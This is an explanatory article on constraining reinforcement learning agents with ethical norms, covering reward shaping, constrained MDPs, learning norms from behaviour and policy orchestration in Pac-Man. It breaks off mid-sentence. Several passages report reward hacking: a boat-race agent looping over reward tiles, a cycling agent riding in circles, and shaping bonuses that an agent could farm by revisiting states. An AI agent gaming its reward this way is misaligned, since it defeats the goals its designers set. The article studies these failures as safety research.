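# Ethical constraints on reward-maximizing reinforcement learning agents

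## How a reward-maximizing agent learns, and where a constraint can be added

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The reward is a number that the designers assign to events, such as points in a game or the distance a robot has walked. The designers specify the goal but not how to reach it, so the agent learns whatever behaviour earns the most reward, including behaviour they would call wrong if the reward does not penalize it.

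Adding norms to reward-maximizing agents is part of machine ethics, the study of how to get machines to behave ethically. A norm is a stated obligation, prohibition or permission, whether moral, legal or social. A violation is an action or state that breaks a norm that applies at that moment. In *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) screened 605 search results for work combining reinforcement learning with machine ethics and kept a few dozen papers.

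### States, actions and Q-values

Researchers describe the agent's problem as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that still matters. This includes facts that norms depend on. For example, an agent cannot learn to repay a debt from ten steps ago unless the state includes the debt.

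At every step the agent observes its state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r and arrives in a new state s′. It tries to maximize the return, the sum of all future rewards, with a reward k steps later multiplied by γ to the power k. At γ = 0.9, a reward loses a tenth of its value for each step of delay. A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the return the agent expects after taking action a in state s. An agent with accurate Q-values only needs to pick the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

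Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, learns those values from experience. The agent starts with arbitrary estimates. After each step, it calculates a new estimate for the action it just took by adding the reward it received to the discounted Q-value of the best action in the new state. It then moves the old estimate a fraction α of the way towards the new one, where α is the learning rate.

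$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

The agent sometimes acts at random to learn about actions that look poor at first. Under the common "ε-greedy" rule, it picks a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest Q-value.

In a small grid, the Q-values fit in a table. A game has far too many states for a table, so the agent estimates Q-values from features of the situation. *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2018) uses a weighted sum, Q(s, a) = θ · ψ(s, a), where ψ lists features such as the distance to the nearest food and θ holds the weights the agent learns. The choice of features limits which norms the agent can learn. If no feature distinguishes a flower bed from a lawn, a penalty for trampling flowers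 also lowers the agent's estimates for walking on lawns.

### Crossing a flower bed

Suppose an agent has to cross a park. It receives a reward of 20 for reaching the goal and −1 for each step. The direct route takes 4 steps across a flower bed, and the detour takes 8 steps on gravel. For simplicity, assume that the agent's first step commits it to a route, and set γ to 1 so that later rewards count as much as immediate ones. The return is 20 − 4 = 16 for the direct route and 20 − 8 = 12 for the detour.

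Q-learning works out these figures backwards from the goal. The last step of either route earns 20 − 1 = 19. With a learning rate of 0.5 and all estimates starting at zero, the Q-value of that step rises to 9.5 after one visit and 14.25 after two, then approaches 19. The step before it is worth 18, the one before that 17, and so on back to the start, where the first step is worth 16 on the direct route and 12 on the detour. The agent therefore takes the direct route, through the flowers.

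The flowers don't enter this calculation, so every number would be the same if the bed were concrete, and further training would only make the 16 and the 12 more exact. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar experiment, in which a box stands between the agent and its goal on a small grid. If the agent takes the short route, it pushes the box into a corner and can't get it out, while a longer route leaves the box where the agent could still move it back. The agent earns 50 at the goal and loses 1 per step. The researchers also keep a second score, hidden from the agent, that subtracts 10 for a box in a corner and 5 for a box against a wall.

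Leike and colleagues trained two deep reinforcement learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps on this grid and others in the same suite. Both learned to collect the visible reward quite well, but did badly on the hidden score where the two scores differed. The researchers had expected this, because neither algorithm has any mechanism for handling the problem. In *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), a benchmark with more complex environments, side effects fell by 30 to 50% early in training, as the agents learned to concentrate on their goals. After that, the agents kept getting better at the task but became no safer.

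In the park, the agent loses 16 − 12 = 4 in task reward by obeying the norm, which is its compliance cost. A penalty of exactly 4 for crossing the bed leaves the agent indifferent, and any larger penalty makes the detour optimal. This threshold depends on the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, the two routes return about 11.1 and 3.9, a wider gap because the detour delays the prize. A penalty on the first step would then have to exceed 7.3, so a penalty of 5 would not stop the agent from crossing the bed.

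### Five places for a constraint

A designer who wants the flowers to survive can change the reward, the choice between trained policies, the actions available to the agent, the priority order of its objectives, or the limit on the harm it is expected to cause.

Most researchers change the reward. In the tables of Vishwanath and colleagues, 22 papers modify the reward function and 8 the policy. The usual tool is a shaping reward, an extra reward or penalty added to the task reward during training. When the designer keeps a separate moral reward and adds it to the task reward with a weight, the operation has the name scalarization:

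$$R = R_{\text{task}} + w\,R_{\text{moral}}$$

If R_moral is −1 for crossing the bed, the scalarization weight w has to exceed 4. Abel, MacGlashan and Littman, who proposed treating ethical decision-making as reinforcement learning in 2016, also put the ethics into what the agent maximizes.

Extra rewards can backfire. Suppose the designer gives a bonus of 2 for every step on gravel, and the agent can turn round. Each gravel step now nets 1, so the agent can earn more by pacing up and down the path than by reaching the goal. Leike and colleagues built an environment with this problem, a boat race that gives a reward of 3 whenever the boat enters an arrow tile in the right direction. Moving back and forth over one tile earns as much as going round the track. A known safeguard is to give every state a score and add only the difference between the new state's score and the old one's. A round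 trip then earns no bonus. But with γ = 1, every route from the start to the goal also gains the same total, so the direct route keeps its lead of 4. A shaping reward that enforces a norm against the agent's interest has to change these totals, so the designer can't rely on this safeguard and has to look for loopholes some other way.

Often nobody can write down the moral reward. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. The linear version that Noothigattu and colleagues describe treats the unknown reward as a weighted sum of features, such as steps taken and flowers trampled. The learner starts with some weights, computes the best policy for them, and compares how often each feature occurs under that policy and in the demonstrations. It then revises the weights to reduce the difference. If everyone in the park walks 8 steps on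 gravel instead of taking a shorter route through the flowers, a weight of zero on flowers trampled predicts the wrong route, so the learner has to make that weight negative.

Any penalty above 4 explains the walkers' behaviour equally well, so their behaviour gives only a minimum for the value of the flowers. An agent that inferred a penalty of 5 would avoid the flower bed in this park but trample one in a park where the detour took 10 extra steps.

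A designer can also train two separate policies and let an orchestrator decide at each step which one acts. In the park, one policy would go for the 16 and the other would keep off the flowers. Noothigattu and colleagues compare this approach with merging the rewards, and with inferring a single reward from a mixture of norm demonstrations and runs of an already trained reward-maximizing policy. They prefer to combine finished policies because an observer can then see which one is acting at any moment. The two rewards still have to be weighed against each other, because the orchestrator learns from a weighted sum of them, set by a number λ between 0 and 1 that the user chooses. The orchestrator also has to switch policies early enough, since handing over control halfway across the flower bed is too late.

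A filter on actions doesn't alter the rewards or the Q-values. Before each move, it removes every action that would break a norm, and the agent takes the best of those that remain. If the filter removes the first step of the direct route, worth 16, the agent takes the detour, worth 12, whatever the flowers are worth. Normative supervisors, which are reasoning modules that check possible actions against explicit norms, intervene at this point. A filter can also operate during training, when ε-greedy exploration would otherwise occasionally send the agent into the flowers even after its Q-values favour the gravel. But if the direct route begins with a harmless step, a filter that checks only one move ahead lets the agent walk to the edge of the flowers, where it has no permitted way forward.

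Lexicographic selection ranks the objectives by importance. The agent keeps a separate estimate for each one, chooses by the highest-ranked, and uses the next only to break ties. With "fewest flowers trampled" on top, the agent takes the detour whether it adds 4 steps or 400, and no weight needs tuning. However, the tiniest difference in the top objective overrides any amount of task reward. Learned estimates are noisy and almost never tie exactly, so in practice the designer still has to choose a threshold for how close two values must be to count as equal.

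The constrained Markov decision process, which *A Unified Bellman Operator* and similar papers credit to Altman (1999), tracks harm separately from reward.

 It adds a cost function c and a threshold d to the ordinary process. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return J_r(π) among the policies whose expected cost J_c(π) stays at or below d. According to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025), dynamic or linear programming can in principle solve the problem when the state space is small and the model known. For larger problems researchers typically turn the limit into a price λ, the Lagrange multiplier, and *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the resulting Lagrangian problem in one line:

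$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \max_{\pi}\ \ J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big)$$

During training, the agent improves its policy using the current penalty weight, then the algorithm adjusts the weight, and the two steps repeat. The weight tends to rise while the policy exceeds the constraint's limit and to fall otherwise, as *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains.

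Suppose each crossing of the flower bed has a cost of 1 and d is 0.25. The best policy then crosses the bed on a quarter of its trips and averages 0.25 × 16 + 0.75 × 12 = 13. The two routes are equally good when the penalty per crossing is 4, which equals the compliance cost. The designer doesn't need to know this penalty beforehand but does have to choose d, which limits only the average cost per trip. An agent that tramples the flowers on every fourth trip therefore satisfies the constraint. That may be tolerable for flowers, but a norm against running people over would require a threshold of zero.

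### Grid worlds and Pac-Man

Researchers almost never test these ideas first on a machine that could do damage. Leike and colleagues use grid worlds, boards of cells where the agent moves one cell at a time, because the learning problem is very simple and few other factors can confuse the result. They regard these worlds as minimal safety checks, because an algorithm that misbehaves on a ten-by-ten board is unlikely to behave well in a harder setting. Success on the board is weaker evidence of how the algorithm will behave in that setting. Their suite of grid worlds is still in use. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) runs agents on five of its grids and on text scenarios about tasks such as database migration.

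Vishwanath and colleagues are less satisfied with how these agents are tested. Few teams share a test environment, so most papers compare an ethical agent with one that has no ethics, and rarely with a rival method. They also found it hard to see many of the grids with forbidden cells as specifically about ethics; a forbidden cell could equally represent a wet floor.

Several experiments share one setting, Pac-Man. In *Teaching Introductory Artificial Intelligence with Pac-Man*, DeNero and Klein (2010) describe the version they developed for a course at the University of California, Berkeley. They wanted something "both intuitive and rich". Objects moving on a grid are easy to model as a Markov decision process, but even eating all the dots in as few steps as possible is a hard routing problem. The player steers Pac-Man through a maze of dots while ghosts roam the corridors. Eating the last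 dot wins the game, and touching a ghost loses it. Special dots, called capsules, make the ghosts "scared" for a while, during which Pac-Man can eat them safely.

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Eating a dot | +10 |
| Eating the last dot and winning | +500 |
| Eating a scared ghost | +200 |
| Touching a ghost that is not scared | −500, and the game ends |
| Each step | −1 |
| Eating a capsule | 0 |

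In the source code, *pacman.py* by DeNero and Klein, ghosts stay scared for 40 moves and travel at half speed. An eaten ghost returns to its starting place and is immediately dangerous again, so one capsule allows Pac-Man to eat each ghost only once. Pac-Man can win without eating the capsules, so an agent told not to eat ghosts can leave the capsules alone. The program checks for collisions after the ghosts' moves as well as after Pac-Man's, so a scared ghost that moves into Pac-Man counts as eaten and adds 200 points to the score, even though the agent did nothing to catch it.

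The usual norm in these experiments forbids eating ghosts, which makes the game "vegan". This is a useful test because the unmodified game awards many points for eating them. Noothigattu and colleagues use a maze with 97 dots and two capsules, and they put the highest possible score at 2,170, or 1,370 without eating ghosts. The 800-point difference is the value of four ghosts, a little over a third of the maximum. Both figures assume perfect play, so the difference measures the game's incentive to break the norm. The number of points an actual agent loses by complying has to be calculated from the scores it achieves.

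## Adding rewards for behaving as ordinary people do

A designer who writes a moral reward has to list everything the agent might do wrong and give each a number. Wu and Lin (2018) tried to spare designers this work in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They argue that someone building a supermarket robot should be able to concentrate on fetching and paying for items, while a general method teaches the robot to help lost children or report a wet floor. Their method, which they first circulated in 2017, is called ethics shaping and takes its moral rewards from records of how people behave.

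This method relies on the assumption that most human conduct is ethical, whatever goal people are pursuing. Joggers, shoppers and people out for a walk want different things, but hardly any of them step on a child in their way. If the records of human behaviour cover many goals, the habits peculiar to each goal should average out, leaving the habits that everyone shares. Inverse reinforcement learning would need recordings of people doing the robot's own job, preferably well, whereas Wu and Lin need only records of ordinary behaviour, which are easier to collect. They limit their claim to universal rules that don't depend on the agent's task, such as helping the injured.

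### From action counts to a penalty

The records are a list of states and the actions people took in them. For each state, the method counts how often people chose each action and subtracts the average count, which gives a score Δ for every action. A formula from earlier work on human feedback turns these scores into a human policy. Because the scores in a state add up to zero, it simplifies to:

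$$\Pr\nolimits_H(a|s) \propto \left(\frac{C}{1-C}\right)^{\Delta_{s,a}}$$

Wu and Lin set C, the confidence that a recorded choice was the right one, to 0.95. Each extra time people chose one action over another therefore multiplies the ratio of the first action's probability to the second's by 0.95/0.05 = 19. If people took three of four actions once each and never took the fourth, the fourth gets a probability of 1/58 (about 0.017) and the others get about 0.33 each.

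The formula uses only the differences between counts, so the result is the same if people took the fourth action 10 times and the others 11 times each. It then treats an action that people chose in 10 of 43 cases as one they almost never choose. The formula assumes that each state has exactly one optimal action, so with plenty of data it treats the most popular choice as nearly certain to be optimal.

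The method also turns the agent's Q-values into probabilities, Pr_Q, which are higher for actions with higher Q-values. It then measures how far the agent's probabilities are from the human ones with the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

$$D_{KL} = \sum_a \Pr\nolimits_Q(a|s)\,\ln\frac{\Pr_Q(a|s)}{\Pr_H(a|s)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and grows large when the agent favours something people avoid. The shaping reward H for an action has three cases:

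$$H(s,a)=\begin{cases}-c_n D_{KL} & \text{if } \Pr_Q(a|s)>\Pr_H(a|s) \text{ and } \Pr_H(a|s)<\tau_n\\[2pt] \;\;\,c_p D_{KL} & \text{if } \Pr_Q(a|s)<\Pr_H(a|s) \text{ and } \Pr_H(a|s)>\tau_p\\[2pt] \;\;\,0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The threshold τ_n is close to zero, so the agent receives a penalty for an action that people hardly ever take and that it favours more than they do. The threshold τ_p is high, so the agent receives a bonus for an action that people nearly always take and that it neglects. For all other actions, the agent receives only the task reward. The designer sets the weight of the penalties with c_n and of the bonuses with c_p.

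Suppose people in some state take four actions with probabilities 0.01, 0.33, 0.33 and 0.33, while the agent's probabilities are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The first action contributes 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.01) ≈ 2.97 to the divergence, and each of the others contributes 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.33) ≈ −0.12. The total is about 2.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If τ_n is 0.05, the agent receives a shaping reward of −2.6 c_n for the first action.

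This penalty shrinks as the agent learns. Suppose the forbidden action is worth 4 more than each of the other three, as much as the agent saved by crossing the flower bed. When the divergence is 2.6 nats, a weight of 1.6 is enough to offset that advantage. When the agent rates all four actions equally, at 0.25 each, the divergence is only 0.6 nats, and the weight must exceed 6.7 to keep the estimate for the forbidden action below the others. With a smaller weight, that estimate rises above the others again as the penalty shrinks.

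### Three experiments with synthetic people

Wu and Lin tested the method by comparing SARSA with and without ethics shaping in three simulated worlds. SARSA is similar to Q-learning, but it updates its estimates using the action the agent takes next instead of the best one available.

In Grab a Milk, a robot crosses a 10-by-10 grid from one corner to a carton of milk in the opposite corner. It earns 20 for reaching the milk and −1 for every other step. The room also holds 16 babies, five of them crying. Entering a crying baby's cell comforts the baby and entering a quiet baby's cell hurts it, but the task reward ignores both. With ethics shaping, the robot comforted more crying babies and hurt fewer quiet ones, averaged over 1,000 runs, and it comforted more babies than the simulated people did. Wu and Lin attribute this to planning, because the robot learns from later rewards that a route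 past several crying babies is worth taking, while the simulated people react only to babies next to them. Over 150 runs, the extra duties did not significantly affect how quickly the robot learned to reach the milk.

In this room, it is unusually easy to obey the norm without taking extra steps. Every shortest route takes nine steps in each of two directions, in any order, so there are 48,620 of them. If the 11 quiet babies were in random cells, about one shortest route in nine would miss them all, which is more than 5,000 routes on average. Any penalty, however small, is enough to make the agent pick one of these. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether the shaping would still work when avoiding a baby requires extra steps.

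In the harder Driving and Avoiding task, the agent drives faster than the surrounding traffic, loses 20 points for a collision and earns 0.5 points for each step it stays in its lane. Injured cats lie in some lanes, and sometimes the car has to hit either a cat or another car. Over 150 runs, the agent with ethics shaping hit significantly fewer cats than the agent without it, and the two did not differ significantly in collisions or total reward.

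Driving and Rescuing uses a similar road but reverses the duty. Elderly people with dementia are stranded in traffic, and the agent rescues them by driving through their positions, which in this simulation takes no time and does no harm. The agent with ethics shaping rescued far more people than the agent without it and had about as many collisions. Its task reward was slightly lower, which Wu and Lin attribute to its lane changes. They report violations in all three worlds only as learning curves, without totals, so the size of the improvement is hard to state.

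Wu and Lin generated the "human" records with random walks that followed ethical rules they had written themselves, so none of the data came from real people. In Grab a Milk, a simulated person avoids quiet babies with a probability of 0.95 and goes to an adjacent crying one with the same probability. The simulated drivers avoid cats first and collisions second. The experiments show that ethics shaping can teach an agent a norm that somebody has already written down, but they don't test whether ordinary behaviour contains the right norms.

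Using random walkers also simplifies the test because they have no destination. Real shoppers share habits unrelated to ethics, such as keeping to the main aisles, and a robot might be penalized for finding a quicker but unusual route. Wu and Lin also report the best results across different learning rates, discount factors and shaping weights. Choosing the shaping weights requires someone to recognize and count violations, which is part of the work the method was supposed to save.

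*Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* (2023) says that Wu and Lin's ethical component carries over between tasks, but points out that a regulator deciding whether to approve the agent would have to study a large dataset to learn what it will do. A written list of rules is much easier to check.

### Why the shaping has to change the best policy

Reward shaping began as a way to speed up learning, and there the aim is to leave the agent's final behaviour alone. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out when this is possible. Their method, potential-based shaping, is the safeguard from the park example, which adds only the difference between two states' scores. If Φ is a state's score, or potential, the added reward for moving from state s to state s′ is:

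$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

In their proof, they subtract Φ(s) from both sides of the equation that defines the optimal Q-values. This lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other added reward may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends their result to the full set of reward changes that preserve optimal policies.

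The proof explained some notorious failures. In lecture slides on the paper, Klassen (2016) quotes Randløv and Alstrøm, who in 1998 rewarded an agent for cycling towards a goal but forgot to penalize it for cycling away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

Ethics shaping can't use this safeguard because, as in the park, it has to change which policy is best. Potential-based shaping can't even break a tie. In Grab a Milk, a shortest route over a quiet baby and a shortest route around it are equally good, and they stay that way because potential-based shaping changes both returns by the same amount. Wu and Lin's shaping reward can separate the two routes because it depends on the action and on the agent's current preferences, but there is then no theoretical guarantee that the agent won't loop to collect more of it.

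In principle, the robot can collect the bonus for the same baby more than once. The state in Grab a Milk is only the robot's position, so it doesn't record which babies the robot has already comforted. Suppose people next to a crying baby go to it with probability 0.95 and make each of the other three moves with probability of about 0.017, while the agent still rates all four moves equally. The divergence is 1.7, so with c_p = 2 the robot earns a bonus of 3.4 for entering the baby's cell. Stepping out and back in reduces the reward by 2, so each round trip adds a net reward of 1.4.

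But the bonus shrinks as the agent comes to prefer the move, and disappears once the agent prefers it more strongly than people do. When the agent's probability reaches 0.9, the bonus is down to 0.04 and the round trip brings a net loss of reward. This limits loops but doesn't rule them out. The robot in the experiment evidently didn't circle for long, since it learned to reach the milk about as fast as before. Wu and Lin don't say whether a second visit to the same baby counts as another baby helped, which matters for their claim that the robot helped more babies than people did. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) raises the wider worry that ethical reward shaping assumes the agent will act in good faith, although agents tend to find strategies that maximize the reward and defeat the purpose of the norm.

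### When most people break the rule

Speeding is a simple test of the assumption that most conduct is ethical. On British roads with a 30 mph limit, 51% of car drivers were speeding in 2018 and 43% in 2024, according to Road Safety GB's *Speed limit compliance increases in 2024* (2025). The figures come from the Department for Transport's *Vehicle speed compliance statistics for Great Britain* and cover only free-flowing traffic. The department warns against applying them to the whole road network, because its counters are away from junctions, sharp bends and speed cameras.

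Suppose Wu and Lin's formula were applied to 100 cars at one such spot in 2018, with 51 drivers over the limit and 49 within it. The difference of two would make speeding 19² = 361 times as probable as keeping to the limit, so lawful driving would get a probability of 0.3%. With τ_n at 0.01, the agent would be penalized for obeying the law. With the 2024 figures, 43 drivers over the limit and 57 within it, the agent would be penalized for speeding instead. Business Motoring's *Speeding down since 2018, finds DfT* puts the speeding rate at 5am in 2024 at 70%, so with records from that hour the agent would again be penalized for obeying the law. Using plain frequencies would avoid these reversals, but 43% and 57% both lie between a threshold near zero and a high one, so the agent would receive no guidance.

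Wu and Lin could reply that a speed limit isn't one of the universal rules they have in mind. But their formula uses only counts, so it can't be used to distinguish a universal rule from a widespread bad habit. Variety in people's goals doesn't help, because people speed on the way to both work and the beach. The method is more reliable for rules that nearly everyone accepts and follows, such as not running over babies, but those are also the easiest rules for a designer to write by hand.

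The philosophical objection is that what people do doesn't settle what they ought to do. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish systems that mimic human values from systems anchored in ethical principles, and ask which kind better avoids the "naturalistic fallacy" of deriving an "ought" from an "is". In a later paper, *Taking Principles Seriously*, they recommend a hybrid of ethical reasoning and observation.

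The gap between practice and principle also appears when people judge an agent's behaviour instead of supplying examples of their own. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) trained a driving system on human feedback and found that its policy picked up people's moral biases and departed from the utilitarian theory it was meant to follow. Vishwanath and colleagues found that most of the algorithms they reviewed don't specify who decides what is right and wrong. Wu and Lin say the majority should decide, although they made the decisions themselves in their experiments.

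### Scaling the task reward by reputation

*HAVA* (Varys, Sobey and colleagues, 2025) also learns social norms from behaviour but puts written rules above them. The rules cover law and safety and define which actions the agent may take in each state. If the agent picks any other action, the system carries out the nearest permitted one. A separate model, trained on records of human behaviour, predicts which actions people would find acceptable. The agent may break these learned norms, but it is penalised for doing so.

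The price is a loss of reputation, a number w between 0 and 1. At each step, the system measures how far the agent's chosen action is from the permitted actions and from the socially acceptable ones. It converts each distance into a compliance score between 0 and 1 and keeps the lower score, δ. The reputation then changes as follows:

$$w_{t+1} = \min\{\,w_t + \alpha\,(e^{w_t}-1) + 0.001,\;\; \delta_t\,\}$$

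A violation immediately lowers the reputation to δ, and compliant steps slowly restore it. Here α sets the speed of recovery, not the learning rate. At α = 10, an agent with a reputation of 0 needs four compliant steps to recover fully, and at α = 0.1 it needs 45. The system multiplies every positive task reward by w and every negative one by 2 − w, so an agent with a reputation of 0 gets no reward for success and double the penalty for each step. The reputation is also part of the state, so the agent can learn how its past conduct will affect its rewards.

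Reputation can only lower rewards, so unlike a bonus, it can't make pacing up and down earn more reward than it did under the task reward. But once the reputation is at 0, further violations can't lower it and only delay its recovery.

Varys and colleagues first illustrate the method on a grid of 49 cells, nine of them lawn. The agent earns 100 at the goal and −1 for other steps, and the learned norm is to keep off the grass. They calculated the discounted return of three routes at different speeds of forgiveness:

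| α | Compliant steps to full recovery | Worst route across the lawn | Milder route across the lawn | Route around the lawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 86 | 76 | 67 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 75 | 67 |
| 2 | 7 | −5 | 73 | 67 |
| 1.2 | 9 | −8 | 27 | 67 |
| 1 | 10 | −8 | 6 | 67 |

When reputation recovers quickly, the agent can trample the lawn early, behave for four steps and collect nearly the whole prize. The route around the lawn becomes the best of the three only when recovery takes nine steps or more. That route's return never changes, because an agent that commits no violation keeps its full reputation. A designer can therefore keep lowering α until the compliant route has the highest return, without inventing a moral reward. Without any weighing, the worst route would return about 90, so staying off the lawn lowers the return by about 23 points.

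The main experiment uses SUMO, a traffic simulator. The agent must cross a busy junction where a vehicle from the north has priority, and its reward rises with its speed. The written rules are a 50 km/h speed limit and the priority rules. The learned norms are ranges of speed that reflect how drivers accelerate and brake. The agent loses its whole reputation if it strays from a norm by 1 km/h or more. Varys and colleagues compared the full method with an agent that had only the written rules and another that had only the learned norms, each with α = 0.1.

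The simulated human drivers took between 217 and 225 time steps to clear the junction. The agent with only the written rules took about 150, because it accelerated abruptly to avoid waiting. The agent with only the learned norms took about 160. It accelerated like a human driver, but it copied the drivers' occasional speeding and then drove through the junction without stopping. The full method took 225 steps. Its speeds differed from the human ones by 0.8 km/h on average, and a statistical test found no significant difference between the two (p = 0.42), though that doesn't prove they are the same. With faster forgiveness, at α = 10 or 0.5, the agent crossed in about 200 steps, which was still too fast.

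The human drivers were again synthetic. Varys and colleagues generated them with a standard traffic model, using different top speeds and accelerations. They also switched off the simulator's safety rules and crash detection for the agent that ignored the priority rule, so it couldn't learn from a crash. The experiment still shows that written rules can correct for bad driving in the data, because the full method's speed limit overrides the example of drivers who speed. But Varys and colleagues acknowledge that the system can't tell antisocial behaviour from social behaviour when both are legal. If the records include drivers who legally bully their way through traffic, the agent may learn to do the same.

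Another way to teach social conduct is to reward its general features directly. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) did this in a game between a pedestrian and a vehicle. One agent learned from the task reward alone, while another was also rewarded for being predictable, aligning its values with the other player's and taking account of who had the advantage. The agent with the added rewards did about as well as a language model that followed the same principles. The agent with only the task reward did worse and didn't develop these habits by itself.

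### Taking moral rewards from a domain model

Rigley, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *ME*, look for moral rewards outside human behaviour. Ecologists and doctors often base difficult decisions on mathematical models, so the paper proposes training the agent on those models instead of on a programmer's guess. Such guesses vary widely, and the paper cites a survey of self-driving research in which the penalty for a collision ranged from −10 to −1,000.

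They tested the idea on a simulated drone in 20-by-20 grids, with five grids for each of three jobs. On every grid, one agent learned from a model and five others learned from rewards that a programmer had set and adjusted by hand, for a total of 90 experiments.

In the medical job, the drone carries a defibrillator to a patient in cardiac arrest. In the model, the patient's chance of survival after t minutes is 0.549 × t^(−0.584), so each doubling of the delay cuts the chance by a third. The model-trained agent did better than the average hand-set agent but only equalled the best one; a fixed penalty for every step already gives a drone a reason to hurry.

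In the wildlife job, the drone crosses a game reserve, and it loses more reward the more disturbance a model of predator and prey populations predicts. The model-trained agent caused no disturbance on any of the five grids. The hand-set agents often scared animals away despite the penalties, and the difference was statistically significant.

The disaster job had the most mixed results. The drone chooses a route for dropping aid, and the model predicts deaths, people affected and financial damage in each cell. The model-trained agent covered more predicted damage than the average hand-set agent on four of the five grids, and more per cell on three. But the best hand-set agent beat it on some grids.

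These comparisons favour the models somewhat. For the disaster and medical jobs, Rigley and colleagues scored all the agents with the same formulas used to train the model-based one. One programmer wrote all the hand-set rewards, and another might have done better or worse.

Using the models still involves moral choices. To turn three disaster predictions into one reward, Rigley and colleagues multiplied deaths, people affected and financial damage, assuming that all three matter equally. The calculated financial damage rises with local GDP, so that factor gives richer districts a stronger claim to aid. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2025) objects to single-number rewards because they can hide such trade-offs between moral considerations.

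Designers also have to stop the drone from circling over the places where its reward is highest. Rigley and colleagues subtracted the highest value on the grid from every cell's value, so that no step earned a positive reward and the drone could not gain by looping. But this lowers the reward for every step, which favours short routes over longer ones that might reach more people. They still chose the 50-point reward for finishing by hand.

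## Switching between a reward-seeking and a constrained policy in Pac-Man

Most of the methods above add moral rewards to the task reward and train a single policy on the sum. An observer watching the robot in Grab a Milk walk around a quiet baby can't tell whether the shaping reward caused the turn or the robot happened to take another of its many shortest routes. Noothigattu and colleagues, most of them at IBM Research, make this objection to Wu and Lin's method. In their design, one policy pursues the task reward, another follows the norm, and an orchestrator picks one of them at every step. They described it in a 2018 preprint and, more briefly, in a conference paper, *Teaching AI Agents Ethical Values Using Reinforcement Learning and Policy Orchestration* (2019).

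The design extends a simpler film recommender, which Rossi and Mattei describe in *Building Ethically Bounded AI* (2018). A parent gives the recommender examples of films that a child may and may not watch. It learns one policy from these examples and another from the ratings its recommendations receive, and a setting determines how far the examples override the ratings. The recommender treats each recommendation as a separate decision, but in Pac-Man every move changes the agent's next situation, so the orchestrator has to choose between policies that plan ahead.

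### Training the two policies

The norm is the vegan one, which forbids eating ghosts. Nobody gives the agent this rule. It receives 100 demonstrations, which are recordings of a player that avoids eating ghosts, and inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from them. That function weights four features of each step: the number of dots eaten, whether Pac-Man has won, the number of ghosts eaten, and whether Pac-Man has lost. The method first adds up the features over each demonstration, discounting later steps, and averages the totals:

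$$\bar\phi = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}\big(\phi_{i,0}+\gamma\,\phi_{i,1}+\gamma^2\phi_{i,2}+\dots\big)$$

Here φ with subscripts i and t lists the four features at step t of demonstration i. The learner then fits the weights to the four feature averages, one of which is the discounted number of ghosts eaten per demonstration.

Q-learning on the inferred reward produces the constrained policy, π_C. Over 100 games, it averaged 1,268.52 of the 1,370 points possible without eating ghosts, and it ate three ghosts in total. Some of these may have been accidents, since a scared ghost that moves into Pac-Man also counts as eaten.

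Q-learning on the game's own points produces the reward-seeking policy, π_R. Its features include the distance to the nearest food, the distances to the nearest scared and unscared ghosts, and whether the next move could lead to a collision with either kind. The policy averaged 1675.86 points over 100 games, with a best score of 2,144. The norm doesn't account for all of the 407-point difference between the two policies' averages, because they also learned from different rewards for dots, wins and losses.

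Since the constrained policy avoids ghosts, it could play the whole game alone. Noothigattu and colleagues give several reasons for adding the reward-seeking policy. People who are good at showing what to avoid may be poor at scoring points, and some situations are too dangerous or expensive to demonstrate. The agent might also combine the two policies in ways that none of the demonstrators thought of, and earn more than they did without breaking the norm.

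### Choosing a policy by Thompson sampling

The orchestrator treats its choice as a contextual bandit problem. In each round of such a problem, the player observes some information (the context), picks an option (an arm) and sees the reward from that arm only. *Refined PAC-Bayes Bounds for Offline Bandits* (2025) gives the example of choosing which advertisement to show, with a click as the reward. It assumes that the contexts come from a fixed distribution, so showing one visitor an advertisement has no effect on who visits next.

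In Pac-Man, the arms are the two policies. The context consists of a constant 1 and the distance from Pac-Man to the nearest scared ghost. The orchestrator models each policy's expected reward as a linear function of the context, so for each policy it has to learn a base value and how much the reward changes with each extra unit of distance.

A player who always picks the arm with the best average so far may abandon a good arm after a few unlucky rounds. Thompson sampling avoids this by keeping a range of plausible values for every arm. In each round it draws one value at random from each range and picks the arm with the highest draw. Noothigattu and colleagues use a version for linear rewards that Agrawal and Goyal published in 2013. After using arm k in context c and receiving the reward r, it makes three updates:

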